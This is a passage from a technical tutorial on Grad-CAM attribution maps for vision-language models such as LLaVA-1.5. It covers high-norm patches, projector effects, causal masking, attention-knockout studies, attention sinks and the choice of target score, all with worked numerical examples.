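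A concept can also be present in the patch vectors without having its own direction. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* found no clear direction for which way a pedestrian or object was facing in any of six small assistants, although its linear classifiers could detect a pedestrian from the middle of the encoder onwards. In some cases, a linear classifier could still recover the orientation from the spatial arrangement of the patch vectors. A channel-pooled map applies one direction to all patches, and for "Is the pedestrian facing left?" there may be no suitable direction, whereas an elementwise map can use a different gradient at each patch.

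### Bright patches in empty background

The unusual patches that Luo and colleagues found are part of a wider pattern. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 2% of the patch vectors in some large vision transformers have roughly ten times the usual norm (length). These vectors tend to occur in uniform areas, such as sky or a plain wall, where a patch closely resembles its neighbours. In the 40-layer version of DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, they appear around layer 15.

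Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single patch vectors from DINOv2 to find out what the high-norm vectors contain. The classifiers identified the position of an ordinary patch 42% of the time, but that of a high-norm patch only 23% of the time. They identified the type of aircraft in the picture 17% of the time from an ordinary patch and 79% of the time from a high-norm one. Darcet and colleagues infer that the model reuses patches with little information of their own to store information about the whole image. When they trained the model with a few extra input vectors, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image, the high-norm patches disappeared.

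In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in smaller encoders, including the base size of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They also found that some patches in the large version of DINOv2 attracted a lot of attention without having a high norm, although researchers had treated the two as one phenomenon. A map built from attention weights can therefore have bright spots that a map from the same layer's output lacks. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the high-norm problem is considerably worse in SigLIP2, whose released versions have no trained registers. SigLIP2 is the encoder in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

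A channel-pooled map is vulnerable to these patches because its value grows with the length of the vector:

$$M_i=\|\alpha\|\,\|a_i\|\cos\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the patch vector and the weights. Take weights of length 1. A patch on a dog with norm 10 and a cosine of 0.6 gets a value of 6. A patch of sky with norm 100 and a cosine of only 0.1 gets 10, so the sky is the brightest part of the map. An elementwise map suffers less. The language model normalises each token before reading it, so a vector twice as long has a gradient roughly half as large.

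Researchers disagree about whether the high-norm patches in LLaVA-1.5 do anything useful. Luo and colleagues found three to five of these patches per image, with norms above 100, and the language model gave each of them about seven times as much attention as an ordinary visual token. With only these tokens as visual input, the model did well on questions about the general content of simple scenes, but removing them improved its answers about local details.

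In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied the same model and concluded that high-norm patches carry no image-specific information. When they averaged the high-norm vectors within each of 1,000 images, the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 across images. Removing the corresponding visual tokens left the average benchmark score almost unchanged, at 52.8 against 52.7. In their analysis, the language model made little use of these tokens.

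The two groups used different cut-offs for a high norm, 100 and 75, which may explain part of the disagreement. The similarity result is also weaker than it looks, because a few coordinates can dominate the cosine if they are huge and the same in every image. For example, the vectors (100, 3) and (100, −3) have a cosine similarity of 0.998, but a classifier could easily tell them apart by their second coordinates. The removal experiment is stronger evidence that the model can do without these tokens on ordinary benchmarks, though other tokens may hold the same information.

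A bright patch of sky in a heatmap may reflect a summary of the whole scene or only a long vector. On either account, the sky itself is unlikely to be the evidence for the model's output. Plotting the norm of each patch vector next to the heatmap shows whether the bright spots coincide with the long vectors.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, moved the high norms out of the image without retraining. They traced the norms in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons in one layer, then added an untrained token and redirected the activity of such neurons to it. In a LLaVA model based on Llama 3, this removed the bright spots from the language model's attention to the image, and the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. They did not test Grad-CAM, but the change should help a channel-pooled map because it removes the long vectors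 from the grid.

Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues confirms that a high-norm patch loses its own content. CLIP often misclassifies an object with a misleading word written on it. When the researchers moved the high norms onto the patches containing the writing, the success rate of this attack fell from 50.5% to 7.5%.

### A linear projector barely changes the map

If the projector is linear, as in the original LLaVA, then a channel-pooled map of its output is almost the same as one of its input. Let the projector turn each patch vector $a_i$ into a visual token

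$$p_i = W a_i + b$$

and let $h_i$ be the gradient of the score with respect to $p_i$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $a_i$ is $W^{\top}h_i$. Since $W$ is the same for every patch, averaging over the patches gives

$$\alpha^{\text{before}} = W^{\top}\alpha^{\text{after}}$$

The two maps, without the ReLU, are then related by

$$M_i^{\text{after}}=\alpha^{\text{after}}\cdot(Wa_i+b)=\alpha^{\text{before}}\cdot a_i+\alpha^{\text{after}}\cdot b=M_i^{\text{before}}+c$$

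where $c=\alpha^{\text{after}}\cdot b$ is the same number for every patch. The usual rescaling of the map to run from 0 to 1 (min-max scaling) removes $c$ entirely. The ReLU comes before the scaling, however, and it cuts the two maps at different levels.

For a numerical case, take four patches in a 2 by 2 grid, with vectors (1, 0) and (3, 1) in the top row and (0, 2) and (2, 2) in the bottom row. Let

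$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}-3\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \alpha^{\text{after}}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $\alpha^{\text{before}}=(2,-1)$ and $c=-3$, and the maps without the ReLU are

$$M^{\text{before}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&5\\-2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^{\text{after}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\-5&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Min-max scaling makes both maps identical, with values of 0.57 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 0.57 in the bottom row. Applying the ReLU first leaves three bright cells (0.4, 1 and 0.4) in the scaled map from before the projector, but only the top right cell in the one from after it. The model and score are the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from the bias. A user comparing maps from the two places should save the values before applying the ReLU.

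The derivation also answers part of Wall and colleagues' objection that the individual channels of a transformer need not represent visual patterns. If $W$ is an invertible matrix and $b$ is zero, the projector rewrites the same vectors in different channels, and the map does not change. A channel-pooled map therefore does not require each channel to have a meaning, but it does require the average gradient to be a meaningful direction for all the patches, which is still a strong assumption.

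For an elementwise map, the value at patch $i$ after the projector is $h_i\cdot p_i=(W^{\top}h_i)\cdot a_i+h_i\cdot b$. The bias term $h_i\cdot b$ depends on the gradient at each patch, so scaling does not remove it. The elementwise maps before and after the projector agree exactly only if the bias is zero.

### Two-layer and patch-merging projectors

LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer projector, which Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, write as

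$$p_i=W_2\,\phi(W_1a_i+b_1)+b_2$$

Here $\phi$ is GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The gradient with respect to the patch vector becomes

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}=W_1^{\top}D_iW_2^{\top}h_i$$

where $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of $\phi$ at patch $i$. Different patches activate different hidden units, so $D_i$ varies from patch to patch. No single matrix now links the average gradient before the projector to the average after it, and the channel-pooled maps can disagree in more than a constant.

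The disagreement can be large even in a tiny network. Replace GELU with the ReLU, leave out the biases, and connect one input channel to two hidden units so that

$$p=\mathrm{ReLU}(a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)=|a|$$

Three patches with activations of 3, −2 and 1 before the projector have outputs of 3, 2 and 1 after it. If the gradient at each output is 1, the channel-pooled map after the projector is (3, 2, 1). Before the projector, the gradients are 1, −1 and 1. Their average is 1/3, so the map is (1, −0.67, 0.33). The ReLU then sets the middle patch to zero, although it is the second brightest in the map after the projector.

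In this example, the elementwise maps agree, since the products of gradient and activation are 3, 2 and 1 both before and after the projector. The maps agree for any projector that consists of matrices and ReLUs without biases, because multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. In LLaVA-1.5, the agreement is only approximate because the projector uses GELU and biases.

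Projectors that merge patches break the identity even if they are linear. Such a projector usually applies a different matrix to each position within a block, while a channel-pooled map of its input averages the gradients from all of those positions together. Suppose that a projector merges pairs of patches, with one channel, into

$$p=a_{\text{left}}-a_{\text{right}}$$

so that the output measures the contrast across an edge. If the score has a gradient of 1 at every output, the gradient is 1 at every left patch and −1 at every right patch. The average is zero, and the channel-pooled map before the merge is blank. The map after the merge still shows where the contrast is. An elementwise map of the individual patches also keeps the information, although its ReLU may remove one side of an edge.

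### The projector's output or an earlier layer?

The main argument for using the projector's output is that, in LLaVA-type models, these visual tokens carry all the image information the language model receives. Models with DeepStack, such as Qwen3-VL, are the exception. The projector's output also works as a target when the software has switched off gradient recording in the encoder. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) made a similar choice for a different purpose. It rated the importance of image regions in Qwen-style models using the features after the patch merger, because the language model receives those features.

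The visual tokens also have recognisable content by this stage. Fan and colleagues compared them with the language model's word vectors and often found the name of an object in the image among the five closest matches to at least one token. In their experiments, a single token could hold an object's identity, colour and shape, as well as any text on it. They also estimate that about 40% of visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 carry no information specific to the image. A bright cell at one of those tokens is suspect, as it is at a high-norm patch.

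Elementwise maps have a weakness at the projector's output. The value $h_i\cdot p_i$ is the rate at which the score changes as token $i$ grows longer while keeping its direction:

$$h_i\cdot p_i=\frac{d}{ds}\,y(s\,p_i)\Big|_{s=1}$$

As Gröger and colleagues point out, the language model normalises each token before computing attention, so a token's length has no effect on attention in the first layer. Length matters later only because each layer adds its output to the token, which changes a longer token less. A token whose direction matters a lot could therefore have an elementwise value close to zero. A channel-pooled map avoids this problem because it multiplies each token by the average gradient rather than its own.

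In LLaVA-1.5, the projector receives only the patch vectors from encoder layer 23 and processes each one separately. Layer 23 and the projector's output therefore do not differ in completeness or in how much they mix information between patches. Gröger and colleagues found that the first stage of training a projector mainly brings the visual vectors into rough alignment with the language model's input space, and that 10 to 20% of the usual data gives most of the benefit. The choice between layer 23 and the projector's output therefore depends mainly on the mathematical effects described above.

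At a much earlier encoder layer, fewer rounds of attention have taken place, so each vector depends more on the pixels of its own patch. The high-norm patches may not have formed yet, and plotting the largest norm in each layer shows where they first appear. All the patch information that reaches the answer still passes through the layer, but a little of it now travels through the class token, which the map leaves out.

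The drawback of using an earlier layer is that more nonlinear layers lie between the map and the score. The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and it becomes a poorer guide to the effect of removing a whole object as more layers follow. Vectors from very early layers also contain little that corresponds to an object, so an average gradient has less to pick out. These considerations favour the middle of the encoder, roughly layers 12 to 18 in LLaVA-1.5. The evidence for that range is indirect because it comes from attention, linear classifiers and retrained models, not from tests of Grad-CAM maps.

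Making both maps can be more useful than choosing between them. Suppose the map from the projector's output marks a patch of empty grass, while the map from layer 14 marks the dog. A likely explanation is that attention carried information about the dog to the grass patch between the two layers, and the gradient at layer 14 traces it back to the dog. If the grass is bright in both maps and its vectors are not unusually long, the grass itself is more likely to be the evidence behind the answer.

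## What does a map from the language model's hidden states show?

In LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens' activations are no more specific to the question inside the language model than in the encoder, so taking a map from the language model does not make this part of it follow the question more closely. After the projector, the same layers process the visual tokens and the question as one sequence, but the causal mask prevents the visual tokens from attending to the question, which comes after them.

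### The question never reaches the visual tokens

Because LLaVA-1.5 puts the image before the question, the causal mask stops the visual tokens from attending to the question. After layer 1, a visual token's hidden state depends only on the system text, the visual tokens before it and the token itself. Each later layer combines only hidden states of this kind, so the same is true through layer 32. For the same image, the activations at the visual tokens are therefore identical at every layer whether the question is "What breed is the dog?" or "Is the fence broken?", and only the gradients differ.

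A user can confirm this by running the model twice on the same image, with a different question each time, and comparing the hidden states at the visual tokens. The states should match apart from rounding. If they don't, either some text that differs between the prompts comes before the image, or the model does not use a causal mask for those tokens.

PaliGemma, an open-weight model from Google, is an example of the second kind. Bousselham and colleagues describe its attention between visual and text tokens as bidirectional, so a visual token can draw on the question from the first layer onwards. Putting the question before the image has a similar effect in a causal model, although a model trained mostly on prompts with the image first may answer differently. If a user adds a second image after the first question, that image's hidden states depend on the question even in LLaVA-style models.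 In all these cases, changing the question changes both the activations and the gradients, so it is harder to tell which of them caused a change in the map.

The mask also means that, within the language model, a visual token can draw on other parts of the image only if they come earlier in the sequence. The sequence runs row by row from the top left, so a bright cell near the bottom could reflect content from higher up. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme version of this idea, the earlier suggestion that the model summarises the image in its last row of visual tokens. They blocked all attention from the other visual tokens to that row in LLaVA-1.5, and the model's accuracy on 100 questions about objects did not change.

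### A deeper map leaves out what the text has already absorbed

The answer comes from a text position, so information about the image has to move from the visual tokens to the text at some point. A gradient at layer $l$ counts only the transfers that happen after layer $l$. Write $V^{(l)}$ for the hidden states at the visual tokens and $X^{(l)}$ for those at the text positions after the image. With the image first, $V^{(l+1)}$ depends only on $V^{(l)}$, while $X^{(l+1)}$ depends on both $V^{(l)}$ and $X^{(l)}$. The chain rule then gives

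$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial V^{(l)}}=\Big(\frac{\partial V^{(l+1)}}{\partial V^{(l)}}\Big)^{\top}\frac{\partial y}{\partial V^{(l+1)}}+\Big(\frac{\partial X^{(l+1)}}{\partial V^{(l)}}\Big)^{\top}\frac{\partial y}{\partial X^{(l+1)}}$$

The first term covers the information the text positions receive from the image in the layers after $l+1$, and the second covers what they receive in layer $l+1$ itself. Anything that reached the text by layer $l$ is part of $X^{(l)}$, which the derivative holds fixed. No transfers remain after the last layer, so the gradient at its output is zero.

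Suppose an image has two visual tokens, one on a dog and one on its collar, and each holds the number 1 in every layer. In layer 3, a question token adds 5 times the dog's number to its own hidden state. In layer 12, it adds 1 times the collar's number. The score is the total, 6. The gradients at the two tokens are

| Output of layer | Dog | Collar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 to 11 | 0 | 1 |
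| 12 or later | 0 | 0 |

The model relied mainly on the dog, but a map from layer 8 shows only the collar. Most software then divides the map by its maximum, which makes the collar as bright as the dog was at layer 2. The final image does not show that five sixths of the evidence is missing.

A user can see the loss only by comparing layers before rescaling. Gradient size alone can mislead, because normalisation gives smaller gradients to hidden states with larger norms. Multiplying each token's gradient norm by its activation norm roughly corrects for this.

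### Experiments that locate the transfer

Several groups have used attention knockout to look for the layers where the transfer happens. In certain layers, they set chosen entries of the attention mask to minus infinity so that some positions cannot attend to others, then measure how much worse the answer gets.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used six types of question from GQA, a set of questions about real photographs, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" and "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?". They took about 920 questions of each type, kept those each model answered correctly, and recorded the percentage change in the answer's probability. Their main results are for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 40 language-model layers.

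Blocking the question tokens from drawing on the image in layers 0 to 4 cut the answer's probability by about 60% on average. There was a second drop around layer 10, of about 21% for four of the six question types and less for the other two. Blocking the last position from drawing on the question in the middle layers also lowered the probability, by up to about 30% for one question type. But blocking the last position from drawing directly on the image made little difference. So in these tasks, most of the visual information goes first to the question tokens and then to the last position, which produces the answer.

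Zhang, Yadav and colleagues also blocked the patches containing the objects in the question and the remaining patches separately. Blocking the remaining patches mainly caused the early drop, and blocking the object patches mainly caused the later one. They concluded that the model first passes on general information about the image and then the details it needs. The 7-billion-parameter model passed on less information from the remaining patches in the early stage.

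If gradients follow the same pattern, a map from about layer 6 of the larger model would leave out most of the general impression and keep the object-specific transfer. It would look sharper than a map from the projector's output but account for less of the answer, so sharpness is a poor reason to prefer it. The layer numbers are approximate because each knockout covered a window of nine layers, so a drop "at layer 10" comes from blocking roughly layers 6 to 14. A knockout also removes a connection entirely, whereas a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so the two may differ in size.

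Neo and colleagues found more direct transfer to the last position. They asked LLaVA-1.5 questions such as "What is on the bed?", started its answer with "It is a", and blocked attention to the last position in windows of about ten layers. The table shows the remaining accuracy as a share of the original. In the table, "Object" includes one ring of neighbouring tokens.

| Source of blocked attention | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
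|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All other visual tokens | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

With 100 questions, a difference of a few points means little, but the loss of a third of the answers in the last column is substantial. The disagreement most likely comes from differences in the questions. GQA questions usually name the object, and often the possible answers, so the model can gather information about them from the image at the question tokens. "What is on the bed?" does not name the object, so the model may have to get it from the image when it is about to write the word. For such questions, the gradient at layers 10 to 15 should still be useful.

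Long descriptions seem to need both routes. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) gave InternVL2-76B, a much larger model, 80 photographs and the prompt "describe the image". They then blocked certain tokens from drawing on the image, and a language model compared the objects in each resulting description with those in the original. The score was F1, which penalises both missing and invented objects. When the answer tokens could not draw on the image in any layer, F1 was still 0.4, although visual information could reach them only through the prompt tokens. When the prompt tokens could not draw on the image, F1 fell to zero. This may partly be because blocking them put the model in an unfamiliar state, since its output was no longer meaningful text.

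Kaduri and colleagues then let the model run normally up to a certain layer and blocked the image after it. Blocking after layer 40 hardly changed the descriptions, and most of the effect came from layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network. They also found that words for specific objects and attributes drew directly on the matching regions of the image. A map of such a word from layer 20 should therefore still have a strong gradient, while a map from layer 60 would explain almost nothing.

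The layer after which visual tokens can be removed without hurting accuracy depends on the task as well as the model. Zhang, Quan and colleagues, who introduced LLaVA-CAM, call this the cliff layer. They looked for it in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 by removing all 576 visual tokens from a given layer onwards. It was layer 12 for ScienceQA (school science questions), 18 for TextVQA and 24 for POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture. They attribute the early cliff on ScienceQA to complex reasoning that needs more layers after the model has processed the image. It could also mean that many of the questions can be answered with little help from the image.

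Their experiment can also test a target layer for a single answer. The user blocks all attention to the visual tokens after layer $l$ and checks the answer's probability. If the probability barely changes, the visual tokens' hidden states at layer $l$ no longer matter to the answer, and the user should not use a map from that layer, even if it looks sensible. Testing every layer of the 7-billion-parameter model takes 32 runs and no gradients.

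### Object information mostly stays where the object is

A map from the hidden states also relies on the vector at each position still describing the corresponding part of the image. Neo and colleagues tested this at the language model's input. They selected 4,318 photographs, each with a small object that LLaVA-1.5 recognised normally but not when noise covered it. They then replaced some visual tokens with an average token and asked the model for a description.

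Replacing the tokens on the object, about 13 on average, removed it from 33% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Also replacing one ring of neighbouring tokens, for about 33 tokens in total, raised this to 72%. Replacing 40 random tokens removed the object from only 2%. The information is local but extends at least one patch beyond the object's outline. A map with a narrow halo around the object may therefore be correct. Removing the few tokens with unusual norms affected 5% of descriptions, which suggests that the model can name small objects without them.

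In the same experiment, Neo and colleagues also ranked the tokens with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. They used the logit of "Yes" for the question "Is there a [object] in this image?". Replacing the 40 highest-ranked tokens changed 36% of the correct answers to that question, while replacing the 33 tokens on and around the object changed 51%. Integrated Gradients found only some of the evidence, even with 50 steps per image. This is a reason for caution with Grad-CAM, which takes a single gradient at the real input.

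To see what happens to these vectors deeper in the model, Neo and colleagues applied the output matrix to the hidden state of each visual token, which gives the closest vocabulary token. In 170 images with larger objects, 24% of the positions on the object decoded to its name at the best layer for each image, which was on average about the 26th. Some positions decoded to finer details, such as the diamond pattern on a sweater. In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, only 6.5% of the positions on the object decoded to its name, also in the later layers.

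Choosing a layer for Grad-CAM therefore involves a trade-off, since the activations are easiest to interpret around layer 26, when the answer may depend on them very little. Some of their content may also be a by-product. In a picture of apples, background tokens decoded to numbers that looked like counts, but removing those tokens did not change the description.

### Three formulas for the same layers

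LLaVA-CAM keeps the original Grad-CAM's weighted sum of channels and ReLU. Its target score is the sum of the scores of the answer's tokens, $z_{\text{answer}}=\sum_i z_i$. It makes a map $H$ for each of $N$ copies of the image $x$ with random Gaussian noise added to the pixels, and averages them:

$$\text{LLaVA-CAM}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H(x+\varepsilon_n)$$

The averaging suppresses details that depend on the exact pixel values, but it requires $N$ forward and backward passes. Because the ReLU comes before the averaging, some faint positive values also remain in the map. A cell whose value is 1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half ends up at 0.5 instead of 0.

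The published equations do not define how to compute the channel weights from the gradients. The name suggests an average over positions, but the language model's sequence contains both text and image positions, and the equations do not specify which to include.

Ji, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis*, extended LLaVA-CAM to several layers and stated a rule. They average the gradients over the sequence dimension, make a map for each layer, and then average the maps:

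$$\alpha_{l,k}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}G^{(l)}_{i,k},\qquad H=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l\in\mathcal{L}}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_{l,k}A^{(l)}_k\Big)$$

Here $G^{(l)}_{i,k}$ is the gradient at position $i$ and channel $k$, $A^{(l)}_k$ holds the activations of channel $k$, $S$ is the sequence length and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of layers. As written, the first formula includes the text positions, which can change the map completely. For example, if two visual tokens have activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) and both have the gradient (1, 0), averaging over them gives the weights (1, 0) and the map (2, 0), so the first token is bright. Adding one text position with the gradient (−4, 4) changes the weights to (−0.67, 1.33) and the map to (0, 2.67). The second token is now bright instead, although the image tokens and their gradients are the same.

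Restricting the average to the visual tokens takes one line of code. Including the text positions causes a problem that grows with depth, because the gradient fades at the visual tokens but not at the text positions.

This may explain an odd result in LLaVA-CAM, where the maps become scattered in the deeper layers but many features light up again at layer 32. Zhang, Quan and colleagues note that attention to the image also rises there, and suggest that the model uses the image again before it answers. Their own experiments count against that, because accuracy did not fall when they removed the visual tokens from the cliff layer onwards. LLaVA-CAM also divides each map by its maximum, so a nearly vanished gradient appears as bright noise instead of darkness, which would explain the scatter in the deeper layers.

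Bousselham and colleagues used another formula when they included Grad-CAM as a baseline for their own method, DEX-AR. For answer token $t$ and visual token $i$, it is

$$E^t_i=\sum_k\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial o^t}{\partial A^{(l)}_{i,k}}\,A^{(l)}_{i,k}\Big)$$

where $o^t$ is the final logit of the answer token. They add these maps over the answer and rescale the total. The formula has no channel weights, so text positions cannot affect it. But it applies the ReLU before summing over the channels, unlike the elementwise map defined earlier. If one token's channels contribute 5 and −5 while another's contribute 1 and 1, the usual elementwise values are 0 and 2, and the baseline gives 5 and 2. Tokens with large contributions that cancel out therefore look important. The description also leaves the layer $l$ open, so a score for "Grad-CAM" from that comparison belongs to one variant at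 an unnamed depth.

### Visual attention sinks

Some visual tokens receive a lot of attention whatever the text is about. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls them visual attention sinks. In LLaVA-1.5 they are mostly in the background of the image, and they are in the same places for the word "knife" as for "cup". Their hidden states have enormous values in a few fixed dimensions (1415 and 2533 in the 7-billion-parameter model). The beginning-of-text token has enormous values in the same dimensions, so the behaviour probably comes from the language model and not from the image.

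To identify sinks, Kang and colleagues compare these dimensions with the root mean square of the whole vector:

$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in\{1415,\,2533\}}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}x_j^2}}$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions, 4,096 in this model. They count a token as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20, which means that one dimension in 4,096 accounts for about a tenth of the vector's squared length or more. When they blocked the text from drawing on the sinks, performance barely changed. Blocking the same number of random visual tokens caused a significant drop.

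Kang and colleagues studied attention and did not make Grad-CAM maps, but the likely effect can be worked out from the formula. Suppose a channel-pooled map gives channel 1415 a weight of 0.05, and a sink token has an activation of 200 in that channel. The channel alone adds 10 to the sink's value. If the tokens on the relevant object have values around 3, the sink will be the brightest cell in the map, even though it covers only empty background. With a weight of −0.05, the channel subtracts 10 instead, and the ReLU probably sets the sink to zero. A small change in the target score can flip the sign of the weight and so make the bright spot appear or disappear.

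An elementwise map is less affected by sinks, as with the encoder's high-norm patches. Normalisation makes a sink's products of gradient and activation nearly cancel when summed over the channels. The DEX-AR baseline removes the negative products before summing, so it could show a sink as bright even if the sum of all that token's products is close to zero.

The simplest remedy is to compute $\phi$ for every visual token and mark the sinks on the heatmap. This leaves the heatmap's values unchanged, but the user needs to know the sink dimensions of each language model. For a model without published values, the obvious candidates are the dimensions with the largest activations in the hidden state of the beginning-of-text token.

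Deleting the sink tokens from the map makes it cleaner but leaves holes. It also assumes that those tokens carry no evidence. The user can test this for a given answer by blocking attention to them and measuring the change in the answer's probability. Setting only the sink dimensions to zero keeps the cells, but the map is then no longer based on the activations that the model used.

Another option is to divide each hidden state by its root mean square before applying the channel weights. This puts all tokens on the same scale, though a value of 20 or more in one dimension can still stand out. Taking both activations and gradients from the normalised input of the next layer leaves out part of the gradient. That input feeds only that layer's attention, while the unnormalised hidden state continues to all later layers, so the gradient misses any later transfer that bypasses this attention.

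Changing the model's attention is the riskiest remedy. Kang and colleagues moved attention from the sinks to the other visual tokens. This improved several models when they changed only the attention heads that focus on the image, but when they changed every head, LLaVA-1.5 scored zero on all three benchmarks they reported for that test. Even if the change succeeds, the map explains the altered model's answer rather than the original model's.

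### One layer or several?

Ji and colleagues averaged layers 10 to 12 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA models and layers 10 to 14 in the 13-billion-parameter ones, to avoid relying on any single layer. They chose these ranges mainly from earlier studies of where object-level information reaches the question, and did not compare maps from different ranges. The ranges suit their purpose of finding the image tokens behind answers to questions such as "Is the main figure in this picture a nurse?". They would be less suitable for tracing all the image information used in an answer, because the early transfer is over by layer 10.

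Averaging across layers reduces the influence of errors specific to one layer, but it cannot remove an error that all the layers share, such as a sink at the same position in every layer or channel weights that include the text.

Averaging the maps from several layers also counts some transfers more often than others. The map from layer 10 covers transfers from layer 11 onwards, the map from layer 11 starts with layer 12, and the map from layer 12 starts with layer 13. Their average therefore counts a transfer in layer 11 once, one in layer 12 twice, and any later one three times. This hardly matters over three neighbouring layers, but it can reverse the result over a long range. In the example of the dog and the collar, adding the gradients from the outputs of layers 1 to 12 gives the dog 5 + 5 = 10 and the collar 11, although the dog contributed five times as much to the score.

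DEX-AR avoids most of this repetition by computing a separate logit from each layer's hidden state. In the ablation by Bousselham and colleagues, the resulting maps matched labelled objects somewhat better than maps that used the final logit for every layer. However, a logit from an early layer may have little to do with the answer the model eventually gives. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer, computed this way, stayed near zero until about the middle of the network.

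A map from a single layer has a clearer meaning because it covers the information that the model still takes from the image for its answer after that layer. To look at one stage, a user can keep the final score and cut the gradient at the visual positions after a later layer. For example, with the target at the output of layer 4 and the cut after layer 14, the map covers only transfers in layers 5 to 14 and counts each once. In PyTorch, this means detaching the visual part of the hidden states after layer 14 while leaving the text part connected. Several such maps, on a common scale, would show which regions the model used at each stage. Each map needs its own backward pass, and the user still has to choose the stage boundaries.

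## Should one differentiate a logit, a log-probability or a difference between two answers?

For a single answer token, the main options for the target score are its logit, its log-probability, and its logit minus another token's logit. Each requires one backward pass, which carries gradients from the score to the target layer, but the three scores can lead to opposite rankings of the parts of an image.

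### How the gradients differ

Write $\nabla$ for the gradient with respect to the activations at the target layer. The log-probability of token $t$ is $z_t-\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$. Differentiating the second term gives each token's logit gradient, weighted by $e^{z_v}$ divided by the sum, which is the token's probability $p_v$. Therefore

$$\nabla\log p_t=\nabla z_t-\sum_v p_v\nabla z_v=\sum_{v\neq t}p_v\,(\nabla z_t-\nabla z_v)$$

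The gradient of a token's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. Because the probabilities add up to 1, this equals the probability-weighted sum of the differences between the chosen token's logit gradient and every other token's. A log-probability map therefore shows what raised the token's score relative to the alternatives, while a logit map shows what raised the score itself.

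In an assistant, the choice of score changes only the vector that starts the backward pass. If $n$ is the normalised hidden state at the last position, $u_v$ is token $v$'s column of the output matrix and $f$ is an alternative token, then

$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial n}=u_t,\qquad \frac{\partial\log p_t}{\partial n}=u_t-\sum_v p_v u_v,\qquad \frac{\partial(z_t-z_f)}{\partial n}=u_t-u_f$$

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) derives the middle expression, with its sign reversed, as the gradient of a training loss applied to visual tokens. The backward pass from $n$ to the target layer multiplies by the same matrices for all three scores.

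Both Grad-CAM formulas are linear in the gradients until the ReLU, so the maps combine in the same way. If $M_v$ is the map of token $v$'s logit without the ReLU, the map of the log-probability is

$$M_{\log p_t}=\sum_{v\neq t}p_v\,(M_t-M_v)$$

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) proves the equivalent result for a class probability in an image classifier, for both channel-pooled and elementwise maps.

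### A case where the ranking reverses

Suppose a user asks "Is the traffic light red?" and the model's logits are 2 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0 for a single token that stands for everything else. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Patch A shows the traffic light's casing. It raises the logits of "yes" and "no" by 1 each, because both answers make sense only if there is a traffic light. Patch B shows the lit red lamp, which raises the logit of "yes" by 0.5 and lowers that of "no" by 0.5.

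For the log-probability of "yes", patch A gets $1-(0.665+0.245)=0.09$. Patch B gets $0.5-(0.665\times0.5-0.245\times0.5)=0.29$.

| Target score | Patch A (casing) | Patch B (red lamp) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "yes" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Log-probability of "yes" | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| "Yes" logit minus "no" logit | 0 | 1 |

The casing ranks first under the logit, while the lamp ranks first under the other two scores. If removing a patch removed its effect and changed nothing else, removing the casing would lower the probability of "yes" from 0.665 to 0.576, still well ahead of "no". Removing the lamp would lower it to 0.450 and leave the two answers tied, so the lamp matters more in explaining why the model answered "yes".

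The logit map correctly shows that the casing raised the score of "yes" more than the lamp did. It would be the better map for checking whether the model had located the traffic light at all.

### Shifts that all the logits share

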